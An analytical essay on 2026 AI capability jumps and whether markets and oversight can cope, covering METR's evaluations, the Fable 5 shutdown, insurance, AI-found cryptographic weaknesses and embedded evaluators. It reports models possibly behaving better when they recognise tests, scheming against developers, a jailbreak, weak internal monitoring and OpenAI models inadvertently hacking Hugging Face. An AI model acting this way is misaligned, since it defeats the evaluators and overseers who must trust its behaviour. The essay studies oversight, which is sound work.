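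The best evidence against steady progress comes from METR's several-month study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), who didn't work on the study, reports its main finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the preceding year, according to an internal index that combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

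Cotra argues that such acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If she is right, past growth rates will be a poor guide to the next two years. But a doubled pace is different from a sudden jump. The index also covers one company, whereas METR's chart covers public models from several.

The evidence so far favours rapid and perhaps accelerating growth over a break in the trend. In the trading model, the damage comes from an unlikely jump that arrives after firms have chosen their expertise, but buyers, insurers and regulators can prepare for growth they expect. Even steady growth can leave evaluators without adequate tests if they take longer to replace tests than systems take to master them.

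### Can evaluators keep up?

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a system because it has to set up access, find the tools that help the system perform best, complete about 1,000 runs and check them for cheating. It doesn't have the capacity to do this for every model. When it added Mythos Preview, it had published no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

A two-week delay matters much less than the time it takes to build new tests. On 8 May, METR declared its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it published the new suite on 20 November. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they more than tripled between those dates.

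Longer tasks also take more expert time to calibrate. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. That takes about two hours in total for a half-hour task, but 160 hours for a task that fills a 40-hour week. Fifty such week-long tasks would take 8,000 hours, or about four people working for a year, and that total would double each time the horizon did.

METR has mostly estimated how long humans take on long tasks instead of measuring it. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite. Estimates are cheaper, but they increase the chance of the kind of systematic error ErnestScribbler describes.

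In March, Cotra doubted that her colleagues could build similar software tasks hard enough to measure progress through the end of the year. She guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by then, up from her median forecast of 24 hours in January. METR later produced a suite with tasks that take up to about a working week. This is better than she feared, but METR mostly did not time people on the tasks.

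AI might eventually help evaluators build tests faster. But the failure of the AI-designed evaluations suggests that it can't yet do the hardest part, deciding what is worth measuring.

Evaluators also have to decide how far ahead to build. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Suppose that, in their model, an evaluator with weak tests above level 5 can afford to raise the sensitivity from 0.2 to 2 over one more level:

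| Where the evaluator improves its tests | Average shortfall if the next system is at level 6 | Average shortfall if the next system is at level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Between levels 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Between levels 7 and 8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Building tests just ahead of the frontier works best if progress is gradual. If the next system might be at level 8, evaluators are safer building harder tests, although they would learn nothing from them about a system at level 6. Which tests they should build therefore depends partly on whether progress is steady or comes in jumps.

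### Uncertainty, private knowledge and stakes

A capability jump can make everyone less certain what a system can do, increase how much more the system's developer knows than others, or raise the stakes if something goes wrong. These effects should be distinguished because, in the trading model, uncertainty stops deals only when one side knows more than the other.

METR's widening intervals show that outsiders using its tests became less certain about the best systems, but not how much developers knew. A developer may have harder tests of its own, records of how staff use unreleased models, and data from customers, but it may also be almost as uncertain as outsiders.

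METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers of the public version therefore know much less than Anthropic does. But according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

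A single study can't show whether Anthropic's advantage has grown, but faster progress would tend to increase it. If a developer uses a model for two months before releasing it, and horizons double every seven months, its best internal model has a horizon about 1.2 times that of the best public one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the ratio is about 1.5.

The hacking results are the clearest evidence of higher stakes. Without safeguards, a model that can compromise a hardened network for $168 could do far more damage than one that can't, even if everyone knows exactly what it can do. This is true even if the underlying skill improved gradually, because the harm comes from completed attacks.

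In the trading model, higher stakes and greater uncertainty can each widen the spread of values. This wider spread can be enough to stop deals if developers' own tests stay as accurate as before.

None of these measurements tracks how accurately developers predict their own systems' behaviour. Developers could record their predictions before each release, and an evaluator could compare them with what happened in use. If accuracy fell after a jump, that would suggest that developers, like outsiders, understood the new system less well. If accuracy held steady while public intervals widened, that would mean developers had kept their advantage just as it became more valuable.

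## Have capability jumps broken markets or oversight?

A market or oversight process breaks down, in the trading model's sense, when a deal or approval that would benefit both sides fails because one side fears what the other knows. A falling price doesn't count, because the deal still happens. A refusal that protects people from a system everyone agrees is too dangerous doesn't count either.

Suppose a hospital decides not to buy an AI system for reading scans. If it suspects that the developer is hiding bad test results, a trusted set of results could save the sale. If the law forbids the system, or the hospital has nobody to run it, better information won't help. What would restart a deal is therefore a good guide to why it stopped:

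| Why a deal or approval fails | What could restart it |
|---|---|
| One side fears what the other knows | A result that both sides can see and trust |
| Security: some buyers might misuse the system | Vetting the buyers, or stronger safeguards |
| Nobody has the staff to test or run the system | Hiring, or more time |
| The law forbids it | A new law or an exemption |
| Politics | A settlement, or different officials |
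| The risk is high and everyone knows it | A safer system, or more money for bearing the risk |

Several of these reasons can apply at once, and people don't always give their real ones. A government, for instance, rarely admits to acting on a grudge. So what ended a stoppage is usually better evidence of why it happened than what anyone said when it began.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale. It measured the model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the score rose about as much in two months as it previously had in six. Anthropic worried mainly about hacking, and said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

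Anthropic first gave access to companies that could use the model for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

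Anthropic kept its best model off the market because it feared what some buyers would do with it. It would have had the same fear if every customer had known exactly how capable the model was. The owner of a good car in Akerlof's example also keeps it off the market, but because buyers won't pay enough.

Customers' hidden knowledge did play a part. A customer knows whether it wants to defend software or attack it, and Anthropic can't easily tell. Suppose each honest customer brings a developer $10,000 of profit, an attacker does $50 million of damage, and the developer counts that damage as its own loss. With one attacker in every 1,000 customers, the expected damage is about $50,000 per customer, so the developer does better to sell to nobody. If vetting stops nine attackers in ten, the expected damage falls to about $5,000 per customer and selling makes sense again.

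The April release counts as a market breakdown in a narrow sense, because honest companies outside Project Glasswing lost a deal that could have benefited both sides. The situation is closer to health insurance, where the customer knows more about the risk than the seller, than to a trade between two parties with rival experts. Vetting customers partly solved the problem, but a better test of the model's capabilities wouldn't have solved it.

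OpenAI took a similar approach in September, planning to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

In June, intelligence agencies responded to the new models with a joint statement urging company boards to make sure their defences would hold up in a real incident (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). By then, the American government had gone much further than issuing warnings.

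### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Fable 5 was for everyone, with safeguards meant to block the model's hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both off for all customers.

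According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon describing a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had described the problem only verbally, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic (2026) later reported that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

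In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the reported technique. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release.

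This is the closest thing to an oversight breakdown in 2026. Use of the model certainly stopped, and Anthropic put its users in the hundreds of millions. Both sides also probably stood to gain from approval, because the government approved much the same system less than three weeks later. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original system may have deserved approval too. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

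It is much less clear that the government feared what Anthropic knew. Before Fable 5's release, American officials, the UK's AISI and several private evaluators had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. The government had therefore seen more of this system than regulators usually do, and its bad news came from Amazon rather than from a suspicion that Anthropic was hiding something. When the order arrived, Anthropic had to guess what the government knew.

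A better explanation is that officials feared flaws nobody had found yet. Thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak don't prove that none exists, and even a small bypass suggests that others may remain. In the adverse selection model, buyers and sellers who share the same ignorance can still trade, but such ignorance can keep a regulator from going ahead.

Politics is another explanation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, described a dispute that began months earlier, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at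 Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

The government's treatment of OpenAI gives mixed evidence on this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. This suggests a wider concern than a quarrel with one company. But GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5, stayed on sale without such controls.

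The end of the ban doesn't settle the question either, because more testing, a new safeguard and a political truce all came at about the same time. If the government had published its reasons for imposing and lifting the ban, outsiders could at least judge whether the evidence had changed.

### Why insurers leave AI out

Since late 2025, some insurers have moved to exclude AI from ordinary liability cover, so deals do stop in this market. The insurers may fear that clients know more about the risks than they do, or that one faulty model will lead to claims from many clients at once. The second fear could justify refusing cover even without the first.

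Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, and each pays $12,000 for cover. The insurer collects $12 million and expects to pay out $10 million. If the companies' systems fail independently, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same AI model and one fault would affect them all, the average payout is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An insurer with $100 million in reserves could offer the first kind of cover but not the second, even though no client is hiding anything.

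The two explanations predict different behaviour. An insurer that fears its clients' private knowledge should be willing to cover a system that passes a test the insurer and client have agreed on. An insurer that fears a shared fault should limit its total exposure to any one model, however well that model does in tests.

The new specialist cover gives some support to the first explanation, because Munich Re's performance policy and AIUC's proposed underwriting standard both rely partly on measured results instead of the client's own claims. The amount of cover these insurers would sell against a single frontier model would help show how much the fear of a common fault matters.

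Insurers can also use exclusions to sort clients. An insurer that can't tell which clients use AI can exclude AI risks from its ordinary policy and cover them separately, so that clients who want the cover have to ask for it and answer questions. But the companies most likely to claim are also the most eager to buy, a problem Akerlof described in health insurance. Unless specialist insurers can test their clients, they will need to charge higher premiums than the average AI user would justify.

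Cyber insurance has also changed since the jumps. Insurers are adapting their policies to AI agents that act in unexpected ways, according to a headline linked from Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The article describes a July incident in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. New terms may leave some clients worse off, but an insurer that can change its terms has less reason to leave the market.

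Of the cases here, insurance is the most plausible example of private knowledge stopping deals. But not every exclusion should be counted as a breakdown, because common faults alone could explain many of them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses and Bitcoin

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed weaknesses its models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

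Anthropic was far less open in December. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the 5th, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had told the American government before making the statement.

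The price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, had already started to fall. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to the new standards, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Bitcoin lost more than 10% the next day and dropped below $51,000. Early on 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its price a month before, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

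But the Bitcoin market kept working. 01 Capital's *Bitcoin’s $41,000 Break Tests Market Liquidity as Quantum Migration Moves to Operations* (2026) reports that about $88.3 billion of Bitcoin changed hands in 24 hours. In Akerlof's market the price also falls, but fewer cars sell each time. In 2008, some lenders refused to lend against certain securities at all. The nearest equivalent would be lenders refusing Bitcoin as collateral. Instead, one lender reportedly asked Trump Media for more collateral on a Bitcoin-backed loan, and the company sent $25 million.

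There was little room for adverse selection here, because neither the typical buyer nor the typical seller knew which algorithms were weak. A small number of researchers and officials knew more than traders on either side. One bitcoin is also much like another. The main exception is coins in wallets whose public keys are already exposed, which would be easier to steal if someone learned to work out private keys from public ones. *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), cites a Standard Chartered analyst's estimate of about 2 million such coins. A lower price with heavy trading fits the trading model's prediction for when both sides are equally ignorant, but most other theories would predict it too.

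Some of the selling was forced. Exchanges closed $4.48 billion of traders' positions across all cryptocurrencies in 24 hours, mostly bets with borrowed money that prices would rise. Even if all of them had been in Bitcoin, they would have made up only about 5% of its trading, though forced sales can push a price down disproportionately.

Secrecy probably made the fall worse. The investor Martin Shkreli spread a claim that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to solve the relevant mathematical problems as efficiently as quantum computers. Two senior OpenAI researchers denied it. After the joint statement, the price rose 8%, from about $41,400 to $44,600, 凤凰网 reported, citing the cryptocurrency site CoinDesk. Prices often bounce after a steep fall, so the statement may not explain the whole rise. Still, the two companies helped traders by ruling out some of the worst possibilities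 without naming any algorithms.

Anyone who knew about the discovery in November could also have profited by selling Bitcoin before the warning, much as Hirshleifer's man with the secret forecast sold his poor-year claims. Anthropic said that the two companies had restricted access to the findings. Their reason for secrecy is security rather than fear of what the other side knows, since publication could help attackers before defenders have changed their systems.

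Oversight worked fairly well in this episode. Developers with valuable private knowledge shared it with the government, consulted officials on what to publish, and supported the call for faster upgrades. But customers and independent evaluators still can't check how serious the weaknesses are.

### How people choose among AI systems they can't judge

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary customers react when they can't tell good AI systems from bad ones, which none of these events shows. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

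Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, but a third of the lemons also had a high score. The researchers did not tell these groups how many lemons there were, but everyone learned after each decision whether the answer had been right. The selection of systems changed every time, so participants could not find a good one and stick with it.

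The researchers assumed from earlier studies that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. The last column combines the groups with and without labels, which handed over decisions at similar rates:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy if people avoid systems with low scores | Decisions people handed to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% |
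| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% |

With three lemons, nearly everyone should have used an AI every time, but people did so for only 60% of decisions. With nine lemons, almost nobody should have used one, even with labels, yet people still used one for a third of their decisions. They overestimated how common lemons were when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Thirty rounds of feedback hardly corrected this.

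Akerlof's simple lemons model doesn't predict this pattern, because its buyers know the average quality of what is for sale and leave when it is too low for the price. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' study misjudged the average, so they missed good deals in the better market and accepted bad ones in the worse market. If real customers do the same, a market full of poor AI systems could survive for a long time at its customers' expense.

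The accuracy labels helped people choose better systems but did not help them decide when to use one. People with labels made about 1.2 more correct decisions out of every ten when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Another 30 people were offered nine lemons and one good system, with enough information to identify the good one every time. They still used an AI for only 58% of decisions, and gave up nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. Low use of AI is therefore not by itself evidence that customers fear what developers know and they don't. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons.

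The experiment can't show whether a whole market would collapse. It had no real sellers, so good developers couldn't leave, and the cost of using an AI never changed. The stakes were also small. Participants earned about ten cents for a correct answer, and a bank choosing a fraud detector would take more care than they did.

### Deals that went ahead

AI use and spending kept growing through 2026, which is evidence against a general market breakdown. Investors are a particularly good test because adverse selection is more likely when a developer sells shares than when it sells access to a model. Yet in May, a month after the Mythos Preview announcement, investors invested in Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, as Bove reported. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

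Business customers have not stayed away either. Anthropic has announced that the technology services company TCS will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products with it for banks, hospitals and governments, the kinds of customers with the most to lose from a hidden fault.

The trading model can explain strong demand without assuming that uncertainty stayed low. A more capable system is harder to judge but also more useful, and larger gains from trade can offset a wider value spread. Strong demand therefore doesn't show that private knowledge has become harmless. Private knowledge could still prevent deals with smaller gains, and those losses wouldn't be visible in total spending.

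Developers also widened evaluators' access after the jumps. Anthropic promised the government early access in July, and in the autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI took on embedded evaluators. A developer that mainly feared what a skilled evaluator might find would have narrowed access instead. But Anthropic made its July promise just after the government had forced its best models offline, and both companies wanted to reassure investors and regulators before selling shares. They may not keep granting this access if that pressure eases.

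### Approving too readily

Oversight can also fail by letting through systems that it should stop. Weak tests are enough to cause this, even without fear or private knowledge. In the earlier example, the evaluator's tests are weak above level 5, and they detect nothing above that level in 55% of systems that are really at level 8.

Suppose one system in five is at level 8, the rest are at level 5, and a regulator approves every system with a clean result. Even if the regulator is careful and nobody deceives it, it will approve more than half of the dangerous systems, and 12% of the systems it approves will be dangerous. If the tests were as sensitive above level 5 as below it, fewer than 0.1% of approved systems would be dangerous.

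Fable 5 shows how hard it is to tell the two failures apart. If the bypass Amazon reported was as minor as Anthropic said, the government overreacted in June. If it was a sign of worse bypasses, evaluators had been too easily satisfied before the launch, and the government may have lifted the ban too quickly. The facts fit both accounts, and the government has not disclosed its reasons.

The Hugging Face incident is a clearer case of harm getting past the people responsible for preventing it. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal. This suggests that the developer's supervision was weak, but doesn't show that an outside body approved something it should have refused.

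Mistaken refusals are easier to notice than mistaken approvals. When the government banned Fable 5, Anthropic published its objections the same day, customers lost a product they were using, and the ban lasted 18 days. A developer has no reason to object to a mistaken approval, and the people it endangers may not find out until something goes wrong. A list of known failures will therefore probably overrepresent mistaken refusals.

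## Which arrangements keep evaluation useful after a jump?

A mistaken approval can go unnoticed until the model does harm, so outsiders need better ways to check a developer's claims beforehand. After a capability jump, an arrangement can help by letting evaluators learn more of what the developer knows, making their reports more accurate or more public, or getting harder tests ready sooner. Embedded evaluation, which Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted in the autumn of 2026, helps mainly in the first way.

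### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of this approach. A model can do harm while the developer is still using it internally. Much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot test. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

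Outside evaluators were also running short of hard tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

To evaluate Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. This gave METR far more measurements than it could have made alone, but its conclusion depended on the quality of Anthropic's information. Anthropic also reviewed and edited METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

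In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence behind the company's safety decisions could help malicious users, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the reasoning as they can. It says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

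OpenAI says its first assessments will focus on models during training and internal use. The assessments are meant to complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators a month later. The four include Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

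| Developer and evaluator | People and time | What the evaluator examines | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
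| OpenAI and Transluce | Onsite staff for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and METR | A first phase on one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including what its monitors missed | OpenAI's general terms |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | The inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

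Under OpenAI's general terms, evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic itself decides whether information falls into a category it may redact. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

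Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff will see the models' raw reasoning, many records from training and testing, and some of OpenAI's private evaluations. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve each team member. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

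Apollo's main argument for embedding is that some of the worst risks arise before release, but Transluce can't publish anything about internal-only models. The public will therefore hear nothing from Transluce about that stage of development. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's managers will see them, but customers and insurers won't.

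Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the "meta-transparency" rights Apollo negotiated with OpenAI, which let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can publish the fact that it refused. This gives OpenAI a reason to confirm such statements, much as developers in the unravelling argument have a reason to publish because customers assume the worst of those that publish nothing. The effect is probably weaker here, because OpenAI may also refuse for legitimate security reasons, and readers can't tell why it refused.

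### Checking claims one at a time

Before it signed with OpenAI, Apollo Research set out how it thought such work should go in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The paper is about the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

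The pilot at OpenAI follows this design. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting control.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

Customers can use findings on separate claims more easily than a general judgment that a model is safe. If the third claim held but Apollo couldn't assess the fourth, a customer knows where the remaining risk lies. The claims also depend on each other. If OpenAI can't detect reasoning about subversion, a clean record of internal use proves much less.

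Apollo may not get far enough to settle them. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and outside researchers think the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Six people working for four months is also only two person-years of work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz fears that OpenAI is quietly retreating from Altman's stronger commitment. He also says that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and that some former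 OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

Mowshowitz's criticism is fair given what Altman promised. But a few months with OpenAI's training records is a large improvement on what evaluators had before, and Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment early in 2027. If that assessment has the same limits as the pilot, Mowshowitz will have been right to worry.

Even full access wouldn't guarantee a useful result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators also need expertise suited to the system they assess. She said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that an evaluator who tests a model without its "harness", the software that lets it act as an agent, can badly misjudge it. A better harness may let a weaker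 model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who works at the developer's office but has never built a harness could therefore still underestimate the model.

### What deeper access has changed

Before its staff began working inside Anthropic, METR had spent about a year reviewing the company's risk reports with some access to private material. Those reviews are the best available evidence of what such access adds.

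In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had failed to support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including the results of its own tests.

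In its next big review, published on 20 October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR again thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, thought the company's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

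After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, which would have been impossible with only a customer's access, and found several new vulnerabilities.

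After a capability jump, METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters more than the agreement itself. If models are safe because they lack the ability to do much damage, each improvement in capability makes them less safe, but if they are safe because of good monitoring or training, more capable models might be safe too. A customer who read only that METR agreed might expect the conclusion to hold for the next model.

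On 5 November METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one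 leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was true but omitted most of the uncertainty, and no test of the released models would have revealed the omission. This is a strong argument for letting evaluators read private documents as well as test models.

The second document is the heavily redacted study of research at Anthropic. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

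In the public-report calculation, deals resume once both sides trust the same finding, even if they haven't seen the evidence for it. An insurer that trusts METR could therefore use its conclusion despite the redactions. But a rival evaluator checking METR's reasoning would need the redacted evidence, as would anyone who doesn't already trust METR.

These reviews also came late. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared almost four months later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best systems could by then complete tasks about twice as long. Embedded staff may be able to report sooner because they don't have to request each document and wait for it, but a developer that can delay publication can cancel that advantage.

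### Could the evaluator be captured?

The most serious objection to embedding is that evaluators may become too close to the developer to judge it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

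Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in ten is running a high risk, and that evaluators report "low risk" for 95% of the safe developers. An independent evaluator also mistakenly reports "low risk" for 20% of the dangerous ones, while a captured evaluator does so for 70%. A "low risk" report then lowers the chance that a developer is dangerous from 10% to about 2% if the evaluator is independent, but only to about 8% if it is captured. Readers who don't know which kind of evaluator wrote the report should put the chance somewhere in between.

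METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. But it agreed that the risk was low in all three reviews described above, and if the risk really was low, even a captured evaluator would have agreed. The real test of METR's independence will come when it concludes that a risk is high and Anthropic has a valuable model waiting for release.

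Not paying evaluators removes one source of pressure, and both METR's September assessment and Transluce's pilot were unpaid. But Anthropic and OpenAI can still refuse to let an evaluator in, which the factories in Gujarat could not do. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would address Gyges's point about authority, but it would not prevent friendships from influencing evaluators.

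Embedding also creates a security risk, because it adds people with employee-like access who might leak something. METR now works inside two competing companies, which helps it compare them, but a careless remark could reveal one company's valuable method to the other. Both companies will be tempted to respond by limiting METR's access. The people who know most about frontier AI have also often worked at one of these companies or have friends there, so strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. Excluding anyone with social ties might leave independent evaluators who lack the expertise to understand what they see.

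### Testing without sharing secrets

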